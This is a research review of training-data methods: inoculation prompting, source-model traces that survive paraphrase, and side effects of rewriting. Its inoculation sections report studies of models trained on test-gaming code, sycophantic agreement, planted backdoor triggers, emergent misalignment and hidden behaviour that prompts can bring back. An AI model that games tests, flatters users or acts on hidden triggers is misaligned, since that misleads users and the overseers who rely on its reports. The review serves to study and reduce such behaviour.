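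## Rewriting the instruction so that it names the shortcut

In inoculation prompting, a developer leaves the training answers unchanged and rewrites the instructions to request the unwanted behaviour those answers show. For example, if the answers are all in Spanish, the developer adds "You always speak in Spanish" to the instruction in every training example. After training, the model receives instructions without this sentence, and the developer hopes it won't speak Spanish by default.

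Two teams developed the method at about the same time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, mainly trained GPT-4.1 and put the added sentence in the system prompt. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, mainly used small open models. They put the sentence in the user's message because this did less damage to the model's abilities in early experiments.

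### Why asking for a behaviour can prevent it

Tan and colleagues had a language model rewrite the answers to school arithmetic problems so that every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training on this data, GPT-4.1 wrote capitalised Spanish even in unrelated conversations. When "You always speak in Spanish" came before every training example, the model almost never used Spanish when tested, but it still often wrote in capitals. When the added sentence was about capitals instead, the model rarely wrote in capitals but still often used Spanish.

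Both teams explain this by saying that the instruction leaves the model less to learn. Leaving the capitals aside, suppose an answer begins with a Spanish word. The model gives this word a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary instruction and 0.9 after one that asks for Spanish. The training push on the word is again proportional to $1 - P$, which falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, training does little to make Spanish the default.

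The meaning of the sentence seems to matter. Tan and colleagues trained a Qwen model to answer in Spanish whenever the system prompt was "You are Bob." The same sentence then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, which it had not done before this training. A similar attempt with "You are Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect, so the results only partly support this.

Wichers and colleagues put the explanation into a formula. Let $T(M, C)$ be how strongly a model $M$ shows a trait after an instruction $C$. The initial model is $M_0$ and the inoculated model is $M_s$, while $C_0$ is the neutral instruction and $C_s$ the one that asks for the trait. If training brings the trait to the level $T^*$ found in the example answers, then

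$$T(M_s, C_0) - T(M_0, C_0) = k\,\bigl(T^* - T(M_0, C_s)\bigr)$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to the neutral instruction. Suppose the answers have a trait level of 90 out of 100, and the initial model's level is 10 after the neutral instruction and 70 after the inoculation instruction. With $k = 1$, training raises the neutral level by 20 points, to 30. Ordinary training would have raised it to 90.

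They tested the formula with GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief. Of their experiments, this one most closely resembles the length patterns in ordinary instruction data. When the training instructions asked for a brief response, the model learned almost none of the brevity but became almost as playful as it did after ordinary training. In a second dataset, the answers were empathetic and playful, and inoculating against playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy. Playful replies tend to be empathetic, so asking for playfulness brought out both traits. Inoculating against long answers might similarly remove some useful detail.

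### Restaurant reviews with an ambience tag

The ambience experiment applies the method to an instruction-side cue. Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each review came with a list of the topics it mentioned, such as food, service or ambience. They selected the training reviews so that those mentioning ambience always had a score of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. They reversed this relation in the test reviews, so a model that relied on whether ambience was listed would lose accuracy.

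The instruction gave the range of scores, then the inoculation sentence, then a request to output only a number, and then the review and its categories. The best of the six inoculation sentences was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The table compares it with the worst one and with the main alternatives.

| Sentence added in training | Sentence added at test | Result on the reversed test |
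|---|---|---|
| None | None | Large loss of accuracy |
| None | "All reviews have a sentiment of 0-4 inclusive, regardless of category." | Little better than no sentence |
| "Reviews with the shoe size category have higher sentiment than other reviews." | None | Much worse than naming ambience |
| "Give reviews with the ambiance category a higher sentiment than other reviews." | None | Substantially better than the test-time sentence alone |
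| "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." | None | Most of the lost accuracy recovered |

"Lost accuracy" is relative to a model trained on reviews without the spurious correlation. The paper plots the accuracies as bars without values, so the order of the methods is clearer than the differences between them. Each bar averages at least ten training runs, and accuracy is averaged over the five scores so that common scores don't dominate.

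The shoe-size sentence is a control. It has the same form as the best sentence and is also left out at test, but it helped much less, so changing the instruction between training and test can't explain most of the gain. The inoculated model also did much better than the model before any training. It probably still learned how to score reviews within each range, since the added sentence doesn't distinguish a 3 from a 4.

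Sentences that described the correlation worked better than sentences that ordered the model to follow it, and calling ambience a category worked better than referring to reviews "about ambiance". To predict which sentence would work, Wichers and colleagues added each one to the untrained model's instructions and measured how much more accurate the model was on reviews that fitted the correlation than on reversed ones. This gap had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy after inoculation, so a developer could compare many sentences before training on any of them.

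The tags made this cue unusually easy to describe and learn. In a second version, the reviews had no tags and the cue was any mention of food. Inoculation still did significantly better than all the baselines.

### Cheating code, agreement and insults

The other three settings in the paper concern unwanted behaviour in longer answers. In the coding setting, every training solution returned the one value the visible test required. For example, a function meant to find a number's smallest prime divisor always returned 2. Wichers and colleagues trained a Qwen 2 base model on these solutions with instructions to write code that passes only the given test. With two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems than it had before training, although none of the training solutions was general.

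In one set of arithmetic training data, the user always proposed the right answer, and the model learned to agree. Training with the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the model less likely to accept wrong answers afterward, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. For a model trained on abusive Reddit replies, four of the five instructions tested reduced its harassment score.

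In these settings, how strongly a sentence brought out a behaviour before training was less correlated with how well it prevented that behaviour afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.69. Choosing a sentence this way also can't help if none of the candidates brings out the behaviour at all. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that this often happened with harmful traits, possibly because the untrained model refused the request.

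Tan and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on examples of a narrow fault, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers on other subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated these answers, but the model still learned to write insecure code. A placebo sentence about writing code for users did not have this effect.

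They also planted a trigger, a string of symbols that accompanied all the insecure code. A sentence that mentioned only "an unusual token" made the trigger largely ineffective. The developer therefore doesn't always need to know the exact cue, but does need to suspect what kind it is. If nobody suspects it, an automatic search like those used for ICD and *UNMASK* would have to come first.

### The cue stays in the data

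Inoculation leaves the data unbalanced. If the five sentiment scores were equally common in the restaurant data, the ambience tag would have an information gain of 0.97 bits both before and after inoculation. ICD would rewrite reviews until the gain was close to zero. Inoculation takes much less work and can't introduce mistakes into the answers, because no model rewrites them. But anyone who later trains on the same examples without the added sentence will get the original problem back.

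The trained model can also keep the shortcut. When Wichers and colleagues put the ambience sentence back into the test instruction, the inoculated model relied on the tag more than the ordinarily trained model did. One of the Qwen models trained on cheating code also cheated more when asked to, and became more willing to follow other harmful instructions. Early experiments on code and Reddit replies suggest that longer training weakens inoculation, perhaps because the model gradually comes to interpret the added sentence differently.

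A user might also bring the behaviour back without asking for it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 after inoculated training on insecure code and found misaligned answers under several harmless system prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that similarity in wording to the inoculation sentence only partly predicts which prompts bring the behaviour back. Prompts are more likely to do so when they produce internal activations like those the inoculation sentence produced. Searching test prompts for words from the sentence would therefore miss some of the risk. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which uses a specially trained token in place of an ordinary description, even prompts that negated the inoculation often brought out the misaligned behaviour.

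These results suggest another explanation for the method's success. A model might learn to behave one way when a fixed sentence is present and another way when it is absent, whatever the sentence means. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) examined this in seven set-ups based on the two original papers. In one, they trained a Qwen model on answers that were both French and playful. When they used a single fixed sentence to inoculate against playfulness, it suppressed the French as well. Some irrelevant sentences also suppressed traits, though not in the version with Spanish and capital letters.

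Using thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation sentence restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness. But in most of the other set-ups, rephrasing also restored much of the unwanted trait. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) likewise finds that a small set of inoculation sentences protects better than a large one. Riché and Warncke conclude that, in at least some cases, part of the reported benefit comes from the change of prompt between training and test. They can't say how much, and they ran each condition only once.

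An instruction can describe the training answers too completely. If it asks for everything the answers contain, the model can already produce them without training, so it learns almost nothing from them, good or bad. A low rate of unwanted behaviour would then look like successful inoculation, so researchers also have to check that the model learned the intended skill.

Their seven set-ups did not include the ambience experiment. Africa and Mani (2026) built a similar experiment from the same review dataset in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, but they tested whether training a model to agree with itself changes its reliance on the cue, and found almost no effect. The evidence for inoculation on this cue therefore seems to come only from Wichers and colleagues. Their shoe-size control makes that evidence stronger than a simple comparison with and without an added sentence.

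One possible fix is to include clean examples, which lack the unwanted trait, and leave their instructions unchanged. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests this on data with only 5% clean examples. On average over five set-ups, repeating those examples until they filled a quarter of the training positions reduced the leakage to about the level of training on clean data alone. This fits the earlier evidence that a few counterexamples can greatly weaken a cue. However, the fix reduces the method's main advantage, since somebody has to find or write the clean examples.

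*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that this approach still leaves a trigger, and replaces the English description with a label that users can't type. In its main comparison, the remaining trigger worked at most 6% of the time on every model tested. But the paper describes the trait as hidden behind the label, not deleted, so anyone with the label can presumably still bring it out.

### Naming the feature to be learned

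An instruction can instead name the feature the model should use. The August 2026 experiment on feature strength also tested this, with classifiers trained on passages where two features predicted the label equally well. For a model meant to learn to count figures, for instance, the instruction was to classify passages by how many specific numbers they contained and to ignore everything else. The comparison was a neutral instruction of the same form.

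Naming each feature of a pair in turn gave 1,326 conditions. In the large majority, the fine-tuned model moved towards the named feature. It usually did so even when that feature had been losing, which is the case a developer cares about. Moving towards a feature doesn't mean that it wins, though, and the model moved away from some of the strongest features when they were named, such as leetspeak, which had little room to gain. In the 27-billion-parameter model, naming also helped with difficult features such as lying.

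Naming the shortcut had hardly any effect on linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations while the model stays fixed. The instruction came before the passage, so it could have affected how the model processed the text, but the activations barely changed. Naming a feature seems to influence which information a fine-tuned model uses for its answer, but to have little effect on how the model represents the passage.

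This approach has a practical advantage over inoculation because the developer only has to describe the task, without knowing the cue. But the timing may matter. In the ambience experiment, the instruction to score reviews "regardless of category" had a similar purpose, but it made little difference when Wichers and colleagues added it at test, after the model had learned the shortcut.

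## Traces of the source model after paraphrase

Much instruction data consists of answers written by a language model, and these answers carry that model's habits. A developer might try to remove the habits by having a second model paraphrase the answers. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured the trace of the source model that remains in such text by training a classifier to predict which of several models had written it. If the models all wrote alike, the classifier could do no better than chance, so its accuracy above chance measures the trace.

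### Guessing the source

The researchers collected 11,000 texts from each model, 10,000 to train the classifier and 1,000 to test it. The chat and instruction-tuned models answered prompts from UltraChat, a large set of mostly synthetic dialogues. The base models continued passages from web pages. All the models in a group received the same prompts, so the classifier could not identify the source from the topic alone.

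The classifier was LLM2vec, a language model adapted to turn a text into a list of numbers that represents it. The researchers added a final layer that outputs one score per source model, then fine-tuned the whole model with LoRA. The classifier took the first 512 tokens of each text as input.

| Group | Source models | Chance (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 97.1 |
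| Instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | 25 | 96.3 |
| Base | The same four before instruction tuning | 25 | 87.3 |

Instruction tuning probably makes models easier to tell apart, since the classifier did worse on the base models, although the base models also had different prompts. The trace does not come from the sampling method. When one Llama model answered with two sampling methods, a classifier could tell them apart at most 59.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. The trace also persists across prompt sets. A classifier trained on the UltraChat answers of the four instruction-tuned models scored between 89.9% and 98.9% on their answers to three other prompt sets.

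### Removing one signal at a time

The classifier evidently doesn't need the most obvious cues, differences in length and layout, to identify the source model, although it may use them when they are there. When the researchers asked the instruction-tuned models to answer in a single paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. When they asked instead for plain text without lists or bold type, it fell to 91.4%.

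In the remaining tests, the researchers altered the finished texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in per cent.

| Text given to the classifier | Chat | Instruction-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Punctuation and layout marks removed | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| The same, with the words shuffled | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
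| The same, with the letters shuffled | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Layout marks only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |

Vocabulary alone is mostly enough to identify the source model, even after shuffling the words has destroyed the grammar and the order of the argument. A much simpler classifier that only weighs single words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy on the chat models. The phrases that best identified ChatGPT included "certainly" and "overall", and those for Claude included "according to" and "based on". A developer could delete some of these with a script, but even common words such as "the" and "of" had different frequencies in different models' text.

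Shuffling the letters removes the words as well. The researchers describe the resulting accuracy as close to chance, but 39.1% is nearly twice the chance level for five models. Text length may explain part of the accuracy above chance.

The layout test replaced all the wording with a placeholder and kept only marks such as bold type, headers and bullets. The classifier still identified the chat model 73.1% of the time. Layout is therefore enough for a good guess at the source, but the plain-text test shows that it isn't necessary. The signals overlap heavily, so the accuracy lost by removing one is a poor measure of how much information it carried.

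### What paraphrase leaves behind

Next, GPT-4o mini rewrote all the answers by paraphrasing them, translating them into Chinese or summarising them in one paragraph. The chat models' baseline is slightly higher here than in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why.

| Text given to the classifier | Chat | Instruction-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Paraphrased | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
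| Translated | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| Summarised | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |

These accuracies put a lower limit on how much information about the source remains in the text. If $N$ source models are equally common and the classifier is wrong with probability $e$, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

$$\text{information} \ge \log_2 N - h(e) - e\log_2(N-1)$$

where $h(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$. Knowing the source exactly would be worth $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. The original chat answers contain at least 2.13 of these bits, the paraphrases at least 1.73 and the summaries at least 0.50. Paraphrasing may thus remove some of the information about the source, but most of it remains.

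A paraphrase changes the exact wording but may keep some of the original word choices. Translation into Chinese replaces practically every English word, yet accuracy in identifying the source model was no lower, so those word choices cannot be the whole trace. A translation can still keep the lists and use the Chinese equivalent of a stock opening. But layout marks alone gave only 73.1% accuracy, so the translations must contain something else that identifies the source. The most likely candidates are the points the answer makes, their order and the amount of detail.

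The summaries are the best evidence that content helps identify the source model. One model wrote all of them, each in a single paragraph, so they retain little of the original wording or layout. The source answers also responded to the same prompts. A classifier that is right 58.1% of the time must therefore be relying largely on differences in what those answers contained. For example, if one model suggests five cheeses to replace Brie and another suggests two, a faithful summary will probably reflect the difference. Length could also help the classifier, because a longer answer may lead to a longer summary.

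Classifiers identified the source model with 88.9% accuracy from shuffled words, which had almost no coherent meaning, and with 91.8% accuracy from translations, which had none of the original words. Either word choice or meaning is therefore nearly sufficient by itself, so these results don't establish Sun and colleagues' conclusion that meaning plays a larger role than exact word choice.

### Newer models and fixed content

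Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, repeated the exercise with eight newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V4 Flash. A simple classifier using layout, grammar, vocabulary and a numerical representation of meaning identified the source of 81.4% of the original answers, compared with 12.5% by chance. After GPT-4o mini paraphrased the answers in full, it identified the source of 71.9%.

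The paraphrasing prompt asked for roughly the same length and list structure, so paraphrases in the earlier experiment could keep their layout. The researchers therefore also tested paraphrases with the layout, punctuation, capital letters, and opening and closing words removed. Accuracy fell to 55.9%, which is still more than four times chance.

This classifier had more models to choose from and only about 640 training texts for each, so the lower figures don't show that newer models write more alike. *Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) found that recent models still differ greatly in some habits. In its 2026 sample, contractions such as "don't" ranged from about 1,200 to over 30,000 per million words.

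Accuracy varied widely by task. Modarres and colleagues trained the classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, which contained five kinds of task. It correctly classified 95.3% of answers that gave advice or argued a case, and 84.7% of explanations. Accuracy fell to 35.9% when the models had to rewrite a supplied passage and 39.4% when they had to combine supplied notes. These two tasks leave a model little choice about what to include, so the drop fits the view that much of the trace is in the content. It also suggests that a model leaves a weaker trace when it rewrites a text than when it answers from scratch, though rewriters do add traits of their own.

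Repeated rewriting may remove more of the source model's traces. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025) reports that the differences between research ideas from people and from language models gradually faded over several rounds of paraphrasing. However, some rounds asked for a brief or simplified summary, so they probably removed content as well as style. Such rounds would not suit a developer who wants to keep the answers intact.

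### Passing the trace on through training

A trace in the data affects an assistant only if training transfers it. To test whether it does, Sun and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B answer the UltraChat prompts. They then tuned one copy of the Qwen2.5 7B base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier could tell the two tuned copies apart with 98.9% accuracy (chance is 50%), compared with 99.9% for the original Llama and Gemma models. The copies started out identical, so almost all of the difference must have come from the training answers.

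In the reverse experiment, the researchers tuned two different base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same dialogues generated by ChatGPT. This made the models write much more alike, and the accuracy of telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

The study shows that a trace survives rewriting and, separately, that a model can inherit a trace from its training data. It did not train any model on paraphrased answers, so it does not show that a model would inherit the trace that survives rewriting. A classifier trained to find the source can pick up faint evidence that a model learning to answer questions might never reproduce. The tuned Qwen copies may also have differed mainly in stock phrases and layout, which a rewriter can change. A direct test would use the same rewriter to paraphrase both sets of answers before tuning. *Imprinting* (2026) takes this approach for a behavioural leaning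 rather than a writing style, and finds that the leaning still carries over.

Other studies support the claim that models inherit patterns from the models whose outputs they train on. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which model's outputs a smaller model had learned from. Overlap in word sequences was unreliable, but the smaller models copied their teachers' preferred sequences of parts of speech. Templates of this kind can also act as cues for subject matter.

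The inherited patterns can also survive later training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, examined 12 public models descended from two that had trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Their method counts short sequences of parts of speech and checks whether a model is unusually close to one candidate teacher, given how close the candidates are to one another. It identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher for all 12 models on four sets of prompts, and correctly ruled it out for the two models from before that training. Ten of the 12 had been trained further without any new DeepSeek-R1 answers. The study did not involve paraphrase, but its results make it unlikely that a later round of preference training will erase a source model's sentence patterns.

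### When rewriting hides an author's native language

Rewriting seems to remove traces of human authors more effectively. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained classifiers to sort scientific abstracts into eight groups by the writer's native language, including American and British English. They tuned Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B on 1,600 abstracts and tested them on 1,200 others from three periods. They inferred the writers' native languages from names and affiliations, so some labels may be wrong.

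Language models then rewrote the test abstracts using three prompts, which ranged from proofreading the text to raising it to the standard of a high-quality publication. No model classified abstracts it had rewritten. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of abstracts given a label that should have it) with recall (the share of abstracts that should have a label and were given it). A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would give about 0.125.

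| Period | Qwen as classifier: original / rewritten by Gemma / by GPT-4o | Gemma as classifier: original / rewritten by Qwen / by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 0.726 / 0.372 / 0.462 | 0.715 / 0.569 / 0.528 |
| 2016–2022 | 0.637 / 0.348 / 0.436 | 0.614 / 0.456 / 0.413 |
| 2023–2025 | 0.620 / 0.410 / 0.396 | 0.598 / 0.335 / 0.400 |

The scores fell in every condition but stayed well above chance. Part of the contrast with source models is probably real. An abstract's content depends on the research, so the native-language signal must be mostly in the form, such as the use of articles and subordinate clauses, and rewriting changes the form.

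However, the studies also trained their classifiers differently. Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on the rewritten texts, which shows whether any usable trace is left. Utami and Sasano reused the classifier they had trained on unrewritten abstracts, so their test shows only whether the signs it had learned survive rewriting. If rewriting replaced a Japanese author's typical phrasing with another consistent pattern, their classifier would miss it.

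GPT-4o's style may have skewed the classifier's labels. The precision and recall figures imply that Qwen labelled about half of the rewritten abstracts up to 2015 as American or Korean, although these groups made up a quarter of the set. Before rewriting, it had given those labels to about a quarter. Some of the drop in F1 may therefore come from the classifier's unfamiliarity with GPT-4o's style, and a classifier trained on rewritten abstracts might recover part of the loss.

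A rewriter can also preserve group differences on purpose. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) rewrites students' posts to make individual authors harder to identify, and reports that stylistic differences between groups of students remained.

### When a trace becomes a harmful cue

A trace that a classifier can detect may be harmless. In Sun and colleagues' data, every model in a group answered the same prompts, so knowing the source would not help predict the question. A trace becomes a spurious cue when the source correlates with something that the model being trained is supposed to infer from the content.

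If one model wrote all the maths answers and another all the history answers, the source correlates with the task, and the assistant may learn a different style for each subject. If one model wrote all the refusals, the source correlates with the type of answer, and the assistant may become more likely to refuse after starting with that model's usual opening. In preference data, the source can correlate with the quality label because the stronger model tends to write the better answers. A reward model could then learn to recognise that model's style instead of judging the answers.

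Let $Y$ be the task, answer or quality label, $S$ the source model, and $T$ the trace that remains in the text. If the trace is related to $Y$ only through the source, then

$$IG(Y,T) \le IG(Y,S)$$

The trace can't carry more information about the label than the identity of the source model does. If the sources are balanced across the labels, that information is zero, and the trace doesn't help predict the label, however easy it is to detect.

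Suppose each pair in a preference dataset has one answer from model A and one from model B, and A's answer is marked better in 90% of pairs. A reward model that correctly identifies the source in 99% of pairs, and always chooses the answer it attributes to A, would match the labels in 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 89% of pairs. If paraphrasing lowers its identification rate to 90%, it would still match the labels in 82% of pairs. If A's answer is instead marked better in half of the pairs, the same rule would match the labels in 50%, with or without paraphrasing.

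Balancing the sources would therefore help more here than disguising them. Balancing can be hard, because A may win so often by being the better model, and the developer would need enough pairs in which A's answer is worse. For tasks and refusals, having each source model write some examples of every kind is usually enough.

Balancing the data does not stop an assistant from learning to use its source models' stock phrases and lists by default, because it can learn a pattern in the answers even if that pattern is not linked to any label.

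A developer who knows which model wrote each answer can check the balance by counting. The source of answers collected from the web is often unknown, but a source classifier could estimate the counts if its training data included answers from the likely source models.

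## Unintended changes made by the rewriter

A rewriter leaves traces of the source model in a text and also makes changes nobody requested. If a developer asks it to turn a negative film review into a positive one, it may also correct the spelling and make the tone more formal. These changes can become new cues when only some examples go through the rewriter. They can also damage content the rewriter was supposed to keep.

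### Comparing an original with its rewrite

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) studied unintended changes in order to measure what reward models respond to. These models score answers in place of human judges.

Comparing the average scores of positive and negative film reviews is an unreliable way to test whether a reward model favours positive ones, because the negative reviews may also contain more typos. Reber and colleagues instead had GPT-4o flip the sentiment of each review, then compared the scores of each original and its rewrite. They told GPT-4o to change nothing else, but it nearly always corrected typos too, so the comparison still mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of better spelling.

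Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original sentiment, and compare the two rewrites with each other. Both now have corrected spelling, so the spelling no longer affects the difference. Let $R(y)$ be the reward for a text $y$, and let $\text{Re}(y,w)$ be the text after rewriting, where $w$ is 1 if the feature should be present and 0 if it should be absent. For a text that has the feature, the two estimates of its effect are

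$$\text{single} = R(y) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$$

$$\text{double} = R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$$

For a text that lacks the feature, they are

$$\text{single} = R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(y)$$

$$\text{double} = R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0))$$

The average over all the texts estimates how much the reward would change if one added the feature and kept everything else fixed.

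In one of the paper's tests, the feature is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect. The researchers added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel. The table shows the rewards for one review of each kind and the resulting estimates.

| Review | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice | Single estimate | Double estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, typos in 30% of words | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
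| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Average | | | | −1.0 | −0.05 |

The naive method would subtract −5.2 from −7.6 and conclude that a vowel lowers the score by 2.4 points. A single rewrite still gives an estimated drop of 1 point, because GPT-4o also corrected the spelling when it changed the first letter. With two rewrites, the effect of the spelling correction cancels out and the estimated effect of the vowel is almost zero.

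### When the errors don't cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. One is that the off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Typo repair satisfies this if GPT-4o corrects spelling equally often whether it is making a review positive or negative. The assumption fails if, for example, a rewriter adds lists whenever it lengthens answers and removes lists whenever it shortens answers. The estimated effect of length would then include the effect of lists.

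Some of the paper's examples seem to break this assumption. When GPT-4o made an answer about a criminal justice degree more negative, it turned a list of what the degree "is able to" do into a list of what it is "unable to" do. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the positive version. Both rewrites changed the factual claim along with the sentiment, so the effect of the factual change didn't cancel.

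The second assumption is that the reward is a sum of one part for the target feature and another for whatever the rewriter changes by accident. If correct spelling adds two points to a positive review but only one to a negative review, the effect of positive sentiment is one point larger among well-spelled reviews than among misspelled ones. Double rewriting compares only well-spelled texts, so it would overstate the effect in the original reviews.

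The method also works only if the feature being changed applies to the text. For example, GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, and after two rewrites the question was whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square".

### Tests on artificial and real data

In the full vowel test, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. In a second test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose score should hardly depend on length. They resampled film reviews until all the positive ones were long and all the negative ones were short. The naive estimate rose as this correlation strengthened. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate didn't change.

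A third test used 5,148 answers that people had rated for helpfulness and complexity. The true effect of helpfulness on the reward is unknown, but it shouldn't depend on how often helpful answers in the sample are also complex. The naive estimate changed with this proportion, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant. A single rewrite was therefore adequate in one test and nearly adequate in another, but it failed badly when the data contained a flaw that the rewriter reliably repairs.

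On real data, the naive method gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the apparent length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. The paper shows eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a set of explanations by Reddit users, with their rewards before and after GPT-4o changed their length. The estimated effect of length on these eight answers averages 0.019 with single rewriting and 0.002 with double rewriting, though eight are too few for a reliable estimate. The reward for one answer, written without capital letters, rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o lengthened it, but fell only to 0.147 when GPT-4o shortened it again. Most of the gain evidently came from something other than length, probably the tidier writing, which the single-rewrite estimate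 wrongly includes in the effect of length.

Some preference for length survives the correction. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to make pairs of answers for testing reward models and LLM judges. The models preferred the wordier answer 60.1% of the time and the answer with a list or similar structure 89.5% of the time.

### Comparing rewritten text with rewritten text

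Reber and colleagues measured finished reward models and didn't train any on their rewrites, but their result suggests rewriting every example in a training set, not only those whose cue needs changing. Otherwise the rewriter's unintended changes can themselves predict the label, as in the example of the 200 film reviews.

Training would need only the first of the two assumptions. If the off-target changes are equally common in both directions, a model can't use them to tell which way the rewriter changed an example. The second assumption is about how a reward model adds up its score, which doesn't affect whether the data is balanced. But the off-target changes would have to match in more than their averages, because a model can learn from any consistent difference between examples rewritten in one direction and those rewritten in the other.

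No published study appears to have tested double rewriting in instruction tuning. In the nearest work, which concerns preference data, Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on pairs in which the version with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. This reduced the average difference between how often models and people preferred that version from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also trains reward models on rewritten answers and cites double rewriting as earlier work. In its training pairs, however, a language model rewrites only the rejected answer, adding a superficial feature of the kind the reward model overvalues. The researchers then check that the feature is present and that the preferred answer is still better. The rewriter's habits therefore appear only in rejected answers, so a reward model could reduce its loss partly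 by marking down rewritten text. *RewardExplainer* reports less reliance on superficial features in benchmark tests, but it would be worth rewriting the preferred answers too, without adding the feature, to see whether the gain remains.

Mixing original and rewritten examples isn't always harmful overall. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, correcting some of the bad advice in a training set reduced the rate of misaligned answers more than deleting it did, by 5.1 percentage points for a Gemma model trained on medical advice and 14.9 for a Qwen model trained on financial advice. When the harm comes from the content, replacing it may be worth the risk of introducing a new stylistic cue.

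Rewriting costs little. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. A more serious drawback is that rewriting the whole dataset gives every example the rewriter's style. A model trained on rewritten answers will probably copy that style. If the instructions are rewritten, the model will train on tidier text than its users write, and it might handle real requests less well.

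### Changes of meaning in student essays

Double rewriting balances the off-target changes but doesn't undo them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) measured how large these changes can be, using essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had argued for or against self-driving cars, received expert feedback, and revised their essays. The researchers gave the first drafts and the feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

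The models replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use the same words equally often, was between about 0.2 and 0.3 for the students' revisions. Claude, which distorted the essays least, averaged 0.476 when the prompt asked for a general revision. The three models reduced pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%, whereas the students typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%. Words with positive associations became 37–54% more frequent and words with negative associations 24–38% more frequent.

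The models' revisions also shifted the essays' embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, further than the students' revisions did. The students' revisions shifted them in many directions, while the models' all shifted them in a similar direction. Part of this shift may reflect style, since embeddings don't perfectly separate style from meaning.

Some changes plainly affected the argument. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude, with a prompt to revise the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, so the sentence no longer made sense. The paper illustrates such reversals with examples and doesn't count how many essays had them. (Its figure of a nearly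 70% increase in neutral essays comes from a separate experiment, in which people wrote new essays with a chatbot's help.)

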